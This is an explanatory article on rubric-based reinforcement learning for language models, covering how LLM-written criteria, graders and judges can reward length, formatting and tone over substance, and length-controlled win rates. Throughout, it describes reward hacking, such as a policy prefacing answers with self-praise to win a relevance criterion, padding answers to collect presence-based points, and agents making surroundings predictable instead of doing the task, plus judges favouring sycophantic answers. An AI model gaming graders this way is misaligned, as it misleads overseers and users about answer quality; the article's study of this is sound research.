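# Style mistaken for substance in LLM-written reward criteria, and length-controlled win rates as a partial correction

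## Written criteria as rewards, and the difference between style and substance

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers against a written list of requirements, called a rubric, and making high-scoring answers more likely. People write some rubrics, but other language models now write many of them, often by comparing two answers to the same question and turning the differences into requirements. The answers may differ in what they claim or recommend, but also in length, layout or tone. A rubric that rewards these differences in style can teach a model to write answers that look better without being more useful.

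### Training on scored answers

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, a scoring procedure gives every answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The updated policy then writes fresh answers, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. In one common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an answer's reward counts only in comparison with the other answers to the same prompt:

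advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable, a negative one less.

The reward is easy to compute where an answer key exists. A program can compare the final number of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A letter of condolence or an explanation of a diagnosis can be good in many ways, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect reference answers that cover all the valid ones.

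The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Those choices don't include reasons, so the reward model has to infer what made the preferred answer better, and it may settle on something superficial that happened to go along with quality. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such models can overfit to length and formatting. Rubrics appealed to researchers partly because they might avoid this problem.

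### Rubrics

A criterion is a written requirement that an answer either meets or does not, usually weighted by importance. A rubric is the list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to one prompt. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say that a rubric for language models should state explicit criteria in plain language, have a clear structure, keep its criteria independent of one another, and be worded so that different evaluators can check each criterion and reach the same result.

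Rubrics served as tests before they served as rewards. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, scores each conversation against criteria that physicians wrote for it. In July 2025 Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took the further step of training policies directly on rubric scores, in medicine and science. One of their prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and requests the reasoning along with examples of how emulsifiers might change the result. The rubric, in shortened wording and with the weights that the researchers gave to each label, looks like this:

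| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses the role of solubility-product values | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains, with an example, what emulsifiers could do | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents | Important | 0.7 |
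| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Adds further examples or a short account of how substances dissolve | Optional | 0.3 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which is 5.3 here. An answer that meets everything except the optional criterion scores 5.0 ÷ 5.3, or about 0.94. An answer key is the simplest case of this formula, with correctness as the only criterion and a weight of one.

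Gunjal and colleagues weight their criteria so that factual correctness counts for more than stylistic clarity, but under GRPO the weights ensure this only while answers differ in correctness. Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers that all meet the first six criteria, and eight of them also meet an optional criterion by adding further examples. Those eight receive a reward of 1.00 and the others 0.94. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.97, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.03, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the optional criterion had the weight of an essential one. Once a policy has learned to meet the important criteria, a minor criterion can steer the training on that prompt by itself, so giving a bad criterion a low weight does little to protect against it.

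By 2026 the method had spread beyond its first two fields. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) lists instruction following and agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions, alongside science and healthcare. Rubrics had also become less static. *EvoRS* (2026) describes several recent methods that use comparisons of answers to write or revise the criteria, and some of these methods do so during training.

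### Extractor, grader and judge

A second language model can do three jobs in this kind of work, and each leaves a different opening for style.

An extractor compares two answers and writes new criteria from their differences. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to add criteria to a rubric during training. Its instructions are to look for ways one answer is better than the other, base every new criterion on something in the two answers, and give each criterion a weight. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also builds criteria on the fly from the differences between two answers. An extractor favours style when it turns a difference in presentation into a requirement. Models that write rubrics without comparing answers can have a similar bias. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatically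 generated rubrics tend to stress generic qualities such as clarity and coherence and neglect what is critical to the particular task.

A grader receives one answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Rezaei and colleagues allow their grader no partial credit. Confident or polished wording can lead the grader to mark a criterion as met when it is not. In one known exploit, a policy praises its own answer with an opening line such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader marks the relevance criterion as met. Even a grader that makes no mistakes can't make up for a bad criterion, because it will apply a demand for bold headings as faithfully as a demand for the correct dose.

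An LLM judge picks the better of two answers, or gives one answer an overall mark, without a rubric for the prompt. Any preference it has for length or polish can therefore affect the verdict directly. Instructions against this can be hard to follow. Rezaei and colleagues ask their judge to consider depth and level of detail, and in the same prompt tell it not to let length influence the decision, even though adding detail makes an answer longer.

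Papers do not use these names consistently, and many call a grader a judge. Some methods also mix the two roles. In one variant of their method, Gunjal and colleagues show a model the whole rubric but ask it for a single mark from 1 to 10. The criteria guide that mark but do not determine it, so the model's general impression can still affect it. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence, because a test showing that judges prefer long answers does not establish that extractors write criteria that favour length.

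### Win rate

Judges that compare pairs of answers also provide a common measure of how good a policy has become. The win rate is the average probability that a judge prefers a model's answer to the answer of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues studied, uses 805 instructions. For each one the model under test and the baseline (GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version) write an answer, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. In symbols, with *m* for the model, *b* for the baseline and *x* for an instruction:

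win rate(*m*, *b*) = 100 × average over *x* of P(judge prefers *m*'s answer to *b*'s)

If a model's probabilities of beating the baseline on three instructions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its win rate is their average, 60%. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

Because the baseline stays fixed, results for different models are comparable, but they also depend on how the baseline writes. If the judge favors longer answers regardless of content, a model can raise its win rate by writing more than the baseline does, whatever the extra text contains. Dubois and colleagues therefore proposed the length-controlled (LC) win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

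### Where style ends

Style here means length, formatting and tone, to the extent that they can change without altering an answer's claims or the help it gives. Substance means what an answer claims, how correct and relevant it is, and whether it does what the user asked. A rough test is to imagine an editor changing only the answer's presentation. If the reader loses and gains nothing useful, the change was one of style. This test settles easy cases, such as a closing paragraph that repeats the opening one, but others take more thought.

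A longer answer can be better because it includes a needed warning. In another prompt from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. An answer that explains this is longer than one that only reports the formula's result, but it is better because of the explanation, not the length. A criterion that requires the explanation therefore rewards substance. Requiring "a thorough and detailed response" would also favour the longer answer here, but a policy could meet that criterion just as well with three paragraphs on the history of bicarbonate therapy.

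If a user asks for a table, an answer in prose fails the task, and a criterion that demands the table is as legitimate as any other. If the user doesn't request a format, the value of formatting depends on how the answer will be used. A comparison of five phones on six features is easier to read as a table even if nobody asked for one. OpenAI gave clarity and usability as the aims of formatting when it described the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. One criterion in the data of Rezaei and colleagues is harder to defend. The user wanted an economical plan for a chemical synthesis and a list of its hazards, and the rubric gives 3 points for bold section titles and 2 for suggestions on managing the hazards. A human expert wrote that rubric, so the fault is not limited to language models.

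Tone can also be part of the help, and OpenAI includes personality and tone in its evaluations of whether models behave as intended. A frightened patient who asks about a lump needs accurate information and a clear next step, but an answer that delivers both coldly serves that person badly. A criterion that asks for calm, kind wording is therefore reasonable here, though it should not carry so much weight that a soothing answer can make up for failing to tell the patient to see a doctor. For a question about file formats, the same criterion would reward unnecessary pleasantries.

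Hedging often changes the substance of a claim as well as its tone. "This drug causes liver damage" and "this drug may cause liver damage" are different claims, and if the evidence is thin, only the second is right. Rezaei and colleagues' instructions for a rubric-writing model list expressing uncertainty under accuracy and call for it where evidence is limited. But hedging a settled fact makes an answer worse, so a criterion that rewards "appropriately cautious language" is risky unless it names the uncertain point. Otherwise, a policy can earn the reward by adding "may" and "perhaps" everywhere.

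In all four cases the same feature is right for one request and wrong for another. A style criterion is wrong only when the request does not warrant it, and I will call such a criterion an "unwarranted style criterion". Some practice already follows this rule. Rezaei and colleagues want length, detail and structure to be "well-matched to the user and situation", and Gunjal and colleagues call for a criterion on conciseness only where brevity is valued. Applying the rule requires judgement. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that capture users' unstated expectations, and reasonable people will disagree about what those are, so any count of unwarranted criteria depends in part on who decides what a request implies.

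### Length bias and the value of length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. A judge that often prefers longer answers is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and tends to grow with length. A longer answer can therefore win because it contains more information, but this does not show that it is better. The paper measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction, and a paragraph of irrelevant facts can also be unpredictable.

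A correlation between length and score is not enough to tell whether a judge favours length itself or the useful content that comes with it. Suppose one judge counts useful facts and another counts words, and every extra hundred words in a set of answers brings one more useful fact. Both judges will rank the answers identically, and length will correlate perfectly with score for both, although only the word-counter is biased. Their rankings can differ only when the number of useful facts does not rise with length, for instance when someone pads an answer without adding anything to it. Nor does the absence of a correlation show that a judge is fair, because if the longer answers in a sample happen to be worse, a bias towards length and a sound sense of quality can cancel out.

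It is also hard to decide how much length the content justifies. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length. "Explain photosynthesis" might call for eighty words or eight hundred, depending on who is asking. Dubois and colleagues avoid this decision by separating the direct effect of the model's quality on the judge's preference from an indirect effect that passes through length, and they treat the indirect effect as unwanted. This is correct for padding. But the warning about bicarbonate also makes an answer longer, so part of its value may fall within the indirect effect and be treated as unwanted too.

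## How a difference between two answers becomes a reward

Rezaei and colleagues presented the OnlineRubrics method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. We can use its steps and formulas to trace how a difference between two answers leads to a change in the policy. They show how a difference in style could earn reward, but not how often this happens.

Rezaei and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in rubrics written in advance. In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the milky solid is slightly soluble in acid, which the user didn't ask about, and still gets full marks. Another adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, but gets no extra points. Comparing the two answers could reveal both the padding and the useful remark.

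### The training loop

For each prompt, a training step runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes answers, and so does a control model. The control is either the reference policy, which is the model as it was before training, or the policy from the previous step.
2. The extractor (OpenAI's o3-mini) compares eight pairs, each with one answer from either side. It lists differences that the existing rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
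3. A language model merges the criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. The grader (GPT-4.1-mini) checks the policy's answers, sixteen per prompt, against the old and new criteria together.
5. The grades give each answer a reward, GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, and the policy's parameters change accordingly.

As in the boric acid rubric, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by a total, but here the total includes only the positive weights. Some of the human-written criteria describe errors and have negative weights, so making one of these errors lowers the numerator without changing the denominator.

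The extractor can add eight criteria to human-written rubrics that average about 10 for general prompts and 18 for expert ones, so it can end up writing between 30 and 45 percent of what the grader checks. The extracted set starts empty each time a prompt comes up, so a bad criterion doesn't carry over, but the same extractor with the same instructions may well write it again.

### The extractor's instructions

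Rezaei and colleagues prompt the extractor to identify what makes one answer better. They also ask it to look for signs of reward hacking, which they describe as following the letter of the rubric but not its spirit, and for switches of language that might confuse the grader. The extractor must base every new criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge, and every weight must be a positive whole number. The prompt has no instruction to ignore length, formatting or tone, although Rezaei and colleagues do tell their LLM judge to ignore length.

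The grounding rule keeps the extractor from inventing requirements, but it still allows criteria based on style, because a heading is as much a part of an answer as a fact is, and is easier to point to. The rule can even favour style. If both answers leave out the correct dose of a drug, the rule bars a criterion for the dose but allows one for the clearer headings in one of them.

Merging can increase the weight of a style criterion. The merging prompt calls for aggregating the weights of similar criteria but doesn't specify how. Suppose the current policy uses headings more often than the control. The extractor may then pick out headings in several of the eight pairs, while each factual error appears in only one. If the merging model adds up the weights, the headings criterion gains weight because the difference was common, whether or not it mattered.

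Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use stricter instructions in *RightDiff*, where they train a judge that lists differences before it writes criteria. They warn that shallow differences can turn into plausible-sounding criteria, and that a model that sees both answers often forms a preference first and then writes criteria to defend it. They therefore have a teacher model label each difference as material or immaterial when they prepare their training examples. Length, decorative formatting and filler count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The model that writes the criteria sees only the question and the list of differences, not the answers.

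### A criterion that reverses a ranking

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the rubric has three criteria, weighted 5, 5 and 3. Answer A meets all three in three plain sentences. Answer B has a title, headings and a cheerful introduction, but does not mention rinsing the kettle afterwards. The extractor compares the two answers, detects the difference in layout, and adds a layout criterion with a weight of 4.

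| | Weight | Plain answer A | Polished answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable acid, such as vinegar | 5 | met | met |
| Says how long to leave it in the kettle | 5 | met | met |
| Says to rinse the kettle before using it again | 3 | met | not met |
| **Reward with these three criteria** | | 13 ÷ 13 = 1.00 | 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 |
| Organises the steps under clear headings (extracted) | 4 | not met | met |
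| **Reward with all four** | | 13 ÷ 17 = 0.76 | 14 ÷ 17 = 0.82 |

B now wins, although neither answer has changed and the grader has made no mistake. The ranking flips because the new criterion has a weight of 4, while the one B misses has a weight of 3. If the new criterion had a weight of 2, A would still have won, 0.87 to 0.80. The outcome therefore depends on the weights the extractor assigns as well as the criteria it chooses.

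B leads by only 0.06, whereas A had led by 0.23. In a group of only these two answers, the smaller margin would make no difference, because GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1 either way.

### What group normalisation does to the weight

As the boric acid example showed, a criterion's weight cancels out when the answers tie on everything else. If the policy writes four answers that all meet the three original criteria, and two of them use headings, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whatever the headings criterion weighs. (This uses the population standard deviation; the sample formula gives ±0.87.) If only one of the four uses headings, its advantage rises to 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so a feature that is still rare is reinforced especially strongly.

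The weight does matter when the answers also differ in substance. The next table gives the advantages when all four answers meet the first two criteria. One answer mentions the rinse and uses headings, one only mentions the rinse, one only uses headings, and one does neither.

| Answer | Headings weigh 1 | Headings weigh 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rinse and headings | +1.26 | +1.40 |
| Rinse, no headings | +0.63 | −0.20 |
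| Headings, no rinse | −0.63 | +0.20 |
| Neither | −1.26 | −1.40 |

Training still favours the complete answer without headings over the incomplete one with them at a weight of 1, but favours the incomplete one at a weight of 4.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar cancellation for agents and tests its effects on simulated household tasks. The agents received 10 points for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation between attempts, and normalisation scaled these small differences up to full-sized advantages. As long as the bonus accounts for most of the spread, its coefficient cancels out. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 made no clear difference to the size of the advantages, and in all three runs the agents ended with success rates of 1% or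 less. They had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus. This bonus was not a style criterion, and the groups tied because every attempt failed rather than because every answer was good, but the algebra does not depend on why the main reward is tied.

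*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already criticised the division for giving extra influence to questions on which the rewards barely differ, and proposed leaving it out. Without the division, the headings criterion in the kettle example with four tied answers would produce advantages of ±0.12 at a weight of 4 and ±0.04 at a weight of 1. The criterion would still favour headings, but the size of the advantages would depend on its weight.

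*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division with a reward model whose scores were noisy and close together. The trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. The paper's explanation is that normalisation magnifies tiny differences between answers, including those that are only noise. Random noise pushes the policy in different directions on different prompts, so much of it averages out, but a preference for headings that recurs across prompts keeps pushing the policy the same way.

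### Missing criteria and false ones

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. It concerns the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each change to the policy's parameters. They assume that the true reward, *U*, is a weighted sum over every criterion that matters, and that the rubric contains only some of these. With subscript E for the explicit criteria in the rubric and I for the implicit ones missing from it, the true reward and the rubric's reward are

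U = w_E · f_E + w_I · f_I

R = w_E · f_E

where *w* stands for the weights and *f* for the grades, each 0 or 1. If g_U and g_R are the gradients that these two rewards produce, Proposition 1 of the paper is

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E[‖∇ log π‖²]) × ‖w_I‖₁

The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to small changes in its parameters, and does not involve the rubric. The last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria. If the extractor finds some of them, both that total and the largest possible error shrink.

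The error in the gradient comes from the difference U − R, which is the score on the missing criteria. Subtracting the average of that score changes nothing, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is then at most the square root above times the standard deviation of the score. Since every grade is 0 or 1, that standard deviation can't exceed the total missing weight. The last steps of the printed proof use equals signs where only "at most" is true in general, but the conclusion still holds. A more important limitation is that the proposition deals with raw weighted sums, while OnlineRubrics trains on rewards divided by the total weight and then normalised within each group. The bound therefore motivates the method but doesn't describe its updates exactly.

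The proposition also assumes that everything in the rubric belongs there. Rezaei and colleagues do not treat the case of a false criterion, such as an unwarranted demand for headings, but their proof extends to it easily. Let the false criteria have weights w_F and grades f_F. The difference between the true reward and the rubric's reward becomes w_I · f_I − w_F · f_F, and the same steps lead to

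‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E[‖∇ log π‖²]) × (‖w_I‖₁ + ‖w_F‖₁)

A false criterion adds its own weight to the bound. Suppose the missing criteria weigh 6 in total, and the extractor recovers one of weight 2 but also writes a false one of weight 4. The missing weight falls to 4, the false weight rises from 0 to 4, and the total rises from 6 to 8. Adding criteria tightens the bound only if the recovered weight exceeds the added false weight.

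A looser bound does not prove that the actual error has grown. A false criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the gradient. A false criterion can even help for a while. If the answers with headings also happen to be the complete ones, rewarding headings can also reward completeness when no criterion covers it. Training tends to break that connection, because the policy can earn the reward with headings alone.

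### Four routes from style to reward

A false criterion from the extractor is one of four ways in which style can pay, and each needs a different remedy.

In the extractor route, as in the kettle example, a criterion names a feature of style and the grader enforces it. This can happen with OnlineRubrics, and it can also happen with other methods. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a generator receives answers along with people's preferences between them, and writes criteria that separate the preferred answers from the rest. A filter then checks that the criteria are consistent with those preferences. But if people preferred the longer answer, a criterion that rewards length agrees with their choice and can pass the filter.

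In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a model to write long research reports. They find new criteria by comparing several answers at once, and because they can keep only a limited number, they keep those on which the answers' scores vary most. Scores can vary more on a trivial criterion than on an important one. If four of eight answers use headings, the standard deviation for a criterion about headings is 0.50, the highest possible for a yes-or-no grade. If only one of the eight catches a dangerous error, the standard deviation for that criterion is 0.33, so the criterion about headings ranks higher.

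Even when every criterion concerns substance, the grader may give credit too easily. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the graders used in training with a panel of three stronger models. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader newly marked a criterion as met and all three panel members disagreed. In 36% of these cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the grader credited something the answer did not say, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as text on the right topic that never made the required claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for credit given to an answer that omits the required information or action. An answer that omits the required action can then earn as much as one that includes it, and repeated updates can teach the policy to write generic statements.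 A long, fluent answer that touches on many topics should offer more opportunities for such mistakes, but this is an inference, because Mahmoud and colleagues categorized the errors by type and not by answer length.

There is also evidence that graders do not simply prefer longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six models graded answers against rubrics. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But one family of writers averaged about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, and their mean scores were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that the graders rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, and that longer answers to the same question covered more. The longer family's content could still have been slightly weaker, with a small bonus for length making up the difference.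 Also, 520 characters is only a few sentences, so the result may not hold for answers several pages long.

If graders reward coverage, longer answers can score higher even when the grading is accurate and no criterion mentions length. Most criteria are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. Because the policy has no access to the rubric when it writes, its safest course is to mention every fact, caveat and example that the rubric might contain. A correct guess earns points, and a wrong one usually loses none. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required a check for truth or penalised unwanted content carried 8.6%. Answers that met more of the presence-based criteria also tended to be longer and to make more claims, but the other group showed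 no such association. The researchers call this evidence correlational.

Much of what such a policy adds is content, so whether it counts as style depends on whether it helps the reader. Shortening the answers may not repair them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a variant of rubric training made answers 42% shorter but no more appropriate, and calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". On that account, the damage comes from adding up points for separate criteria, and a policy can pursue those points in short answers as well as long ones.

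Finally, a bias toward style can enter through the LLM judge that compares the finished policy with a baseline. In OnlineRubrics, this judge doesn't affect the reward. Rezaei and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to compute win rates on their own test prompts, and run each comparison twice with the order of the answers reversed. This guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not against a preference for the longer one. If the extractor and the judge are both biased toward polished answers, the extractor will write criteria that reward polish, the policy will learn to produce it, and the judge will report an improvement. OnlineRubrics raised win rates, but that alone can't show that the new criteria were good. When a judge supplies the training reward directly, as in a comparison run that Rezaei and colleagues trained on overall marks from 1 to 10, the same bias affects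 both the policy's training and its evaluation.

Answers can also grow longer when the reward does not favour length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* traces part of the growth in its mathematics experiments to the GRPO formula, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). A long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one, and the policy shifts towards long wrong answers. Longer answers after rubric training do not, on their own, show that a style criterion caused the growth.

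### Criteria against padding

Comparing two answers can turn headings into a requirement, but it can also expose padding. Suppose answer B spends a paragraph on the history of kettles, and instead of the criterion about headings, the extractor writes "Leaves out material that the question does not call for", with a weight of 4. Only A meets this criterion. A's reward is 17 ÷ 17, or 1.00, and B's falls to 10 ÷ 17, or 0.59. Group normalisation would amplify this criterion just as it amplifies one that requires headings.

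Rezaei and colleagues invite such criteria by asking the extractor to look for reward hacking, and some of the criteria it wrote ask for concise answers. Since all new weights must be positive, the extractor has to phrase an objection as something to avoid, and the grader's instructions explain how to mark an "avoids" criterion. Shao and colleagues let their generator write negative criteria as well. In a small test, they trained a model repeatedly on one request for a survey paper, and some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The generator wrote criteria against irrelevant code, and answers containing it became less common.

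An extractor looking for what makes one answer better can easily recognise Python code in a survey paper as a fault, but it may mistake an extra page of caveats for thoroughness. It also needs one answer to be more padded than the other. When the control is the policy from the previous step, both answers may be equally wordy, so the extractor has little reason to mention padding. The original model is a more useful control because its answers have not grown along with the policy's. But this comparison only makes the extra length visible, and the extractor still has to decide whether the longer answer is better.

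## Controlled tests of LLM judges: similar content, different length, format or tone

The influence of style on a language model is easiest to test when the model is the judge, because its verdict either changes or stays the same. Researchers alter one feature of an answer's presentation, keep the content as constant as they can, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Changing one feature at a time

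Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use a simple arithmetic problem about the prices of a book, a magazine and a pen. The original answer works out the price of the pen in three sentences. The padded version does the same calculation but adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and repeats the result at the end. If a judge prefers the original to a rival answer but prefers the rival to the padded version, the padding probably caused the change.

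The main danger is that the edit also changes the content. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), the original sentence is about how exercise helps the heart and muscles and relieves stress. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A judge that prefers the longer version may prefer it for the added advice rather than the length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that even an expansion that adds no information can alter an answer's fluency or style.

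The rewriting model also has its own habits, which might affect the judge's choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the original answer twice, for example by making it longer and then shortening the result. The judge compares only the two rewrites, so both answers carry GPT-4o's habits. They may still contain different facts.

Editing only one of the answers can also hide a bias. If a judge penalizes padding and researchers pad an answer that was already losing, the verdict stays the same and the judge looks unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore pad the better and the worse answer in turn. They also send each original prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on about 9% of open-ended questions. The researchers subtract these chance changes from the changes that follow an edit.

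Finally, a judge's preference for some feature may not be a mistake, so researchers need human votes on the same pairs before they can call it a bias.

### The first tests and RM-Bench

In the 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and put the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer about 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only about 10% of the time. In the same year, Wu and Aji added different flaws to answers and found that judges were more lenient toward answers with factual errors than toward those that were short or had bad grammar.

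Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, systematically tested how reward models, which score one answer at a time, handle conflicts between style and correctness. For each prompt they collected a correct and an incorrect answer, sometimes differing by only one word. In one example, the first answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the second incorrectly says quantum entanglement. A reward model gave them almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47. When the wrong answer also had a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

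Every answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o first writes its usual detailed answer with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists), then removes the formatting to produce a plain version, and finally summarises the plain version to produce a concise one. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons. The grid below illustrates the scoring with invented numbers. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer received the higher score.

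| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, plain | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | 72 | 45 | 36 |
| **Correct, plain** | 88 | 71 | 60 |
| **Correct, Markdown** | 93 | 80 | 73 |

On the diagonal, both answers have the same style, and the average accuracy across these cells (Normal accuracy) is 72% here. Below the diagonal, the correct answer is more elaborate, and Easy accuracy is 87%. Above it, the wrong answer is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy is only 47%. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

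Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model of 2024 on this benchmark, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It therefore did worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer, and on Hard comparisons in mathematics it was right only 28.4% of the time. Not every model favoured the more elaborate answer. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which was also in the top twenty, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

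The three styles differ somewhat in content as well as presentation. In the chat questions, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the plain one, so the concise version must leave out much of the content. In the safety questions, correct answers average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, a larger gap than formatting marks alone could explain. The Hard score therefore shows how often a wrong answer wins by being fuller as well as better presented. Liu and colleagues count every such win as an error, although some readers might prefer a full explanation with one wrong term to a single correct sentence.

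RM-Bench has some relevance to training. Liu and colleagues examined policies trained with four reward models and found that the policies' results depended less on length and Markdown when the reward model had higher Hard accuracy on chat, though four is a small sample. Researchers now also use RM-Bench to test LLM judges and judges that write rubrics, and Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o at 72.5% overall.

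### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether models favor certain features more than people do, whereas RM-Bench tests whether style can hide an error. They used 100 questions for each of five features that language models tend to overuse. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about language processing research. Three people voted on every pair of responses. The researchers voted on the vagueness pairs themselves because this required expertise.

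The table shows how often four reward models, on average, preferred the inflated answer, and how often the majority of the human voters did.

| Feature | Inflated answer | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Says the same at greater length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Uses lists | 89.5% | about the same |
| Jargon | Uses technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | Makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones | about 61% | much less often |
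| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user and echoes the user's words | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of cases. They were prompted only to choose the better response, with no warning about length or style.

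A reward model can favor a feature as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models and the people chose the inflated answer about equally often but disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs.

On length, all three human voters agreed on only about one pair in six. Their agreement score was 71.9%, where a two-to-one split counts as two thirds. The majority still favoured the shorter answer in about two thirds of the pairs, so there is good evidence that the models chose longer answers more often than people did, but much weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap.

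Part of the bias may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which an inflated answer was labeled as the worse one. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, but their disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.6 percentage points.

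A later study, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), reached a different result on formatting. It gave five LLM judges pairs of texts with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%.

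The voters in one study liked lists about as much as the reward models did, while those in the other had only a slight preference for Markdown. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to settle the matter. The questions may explain some of the difference, since the benefits of exercise fit naturally into a list and many explanations don't. An average over many questions can't show where formatting helps the reader.

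### Emotion, authority and hedging

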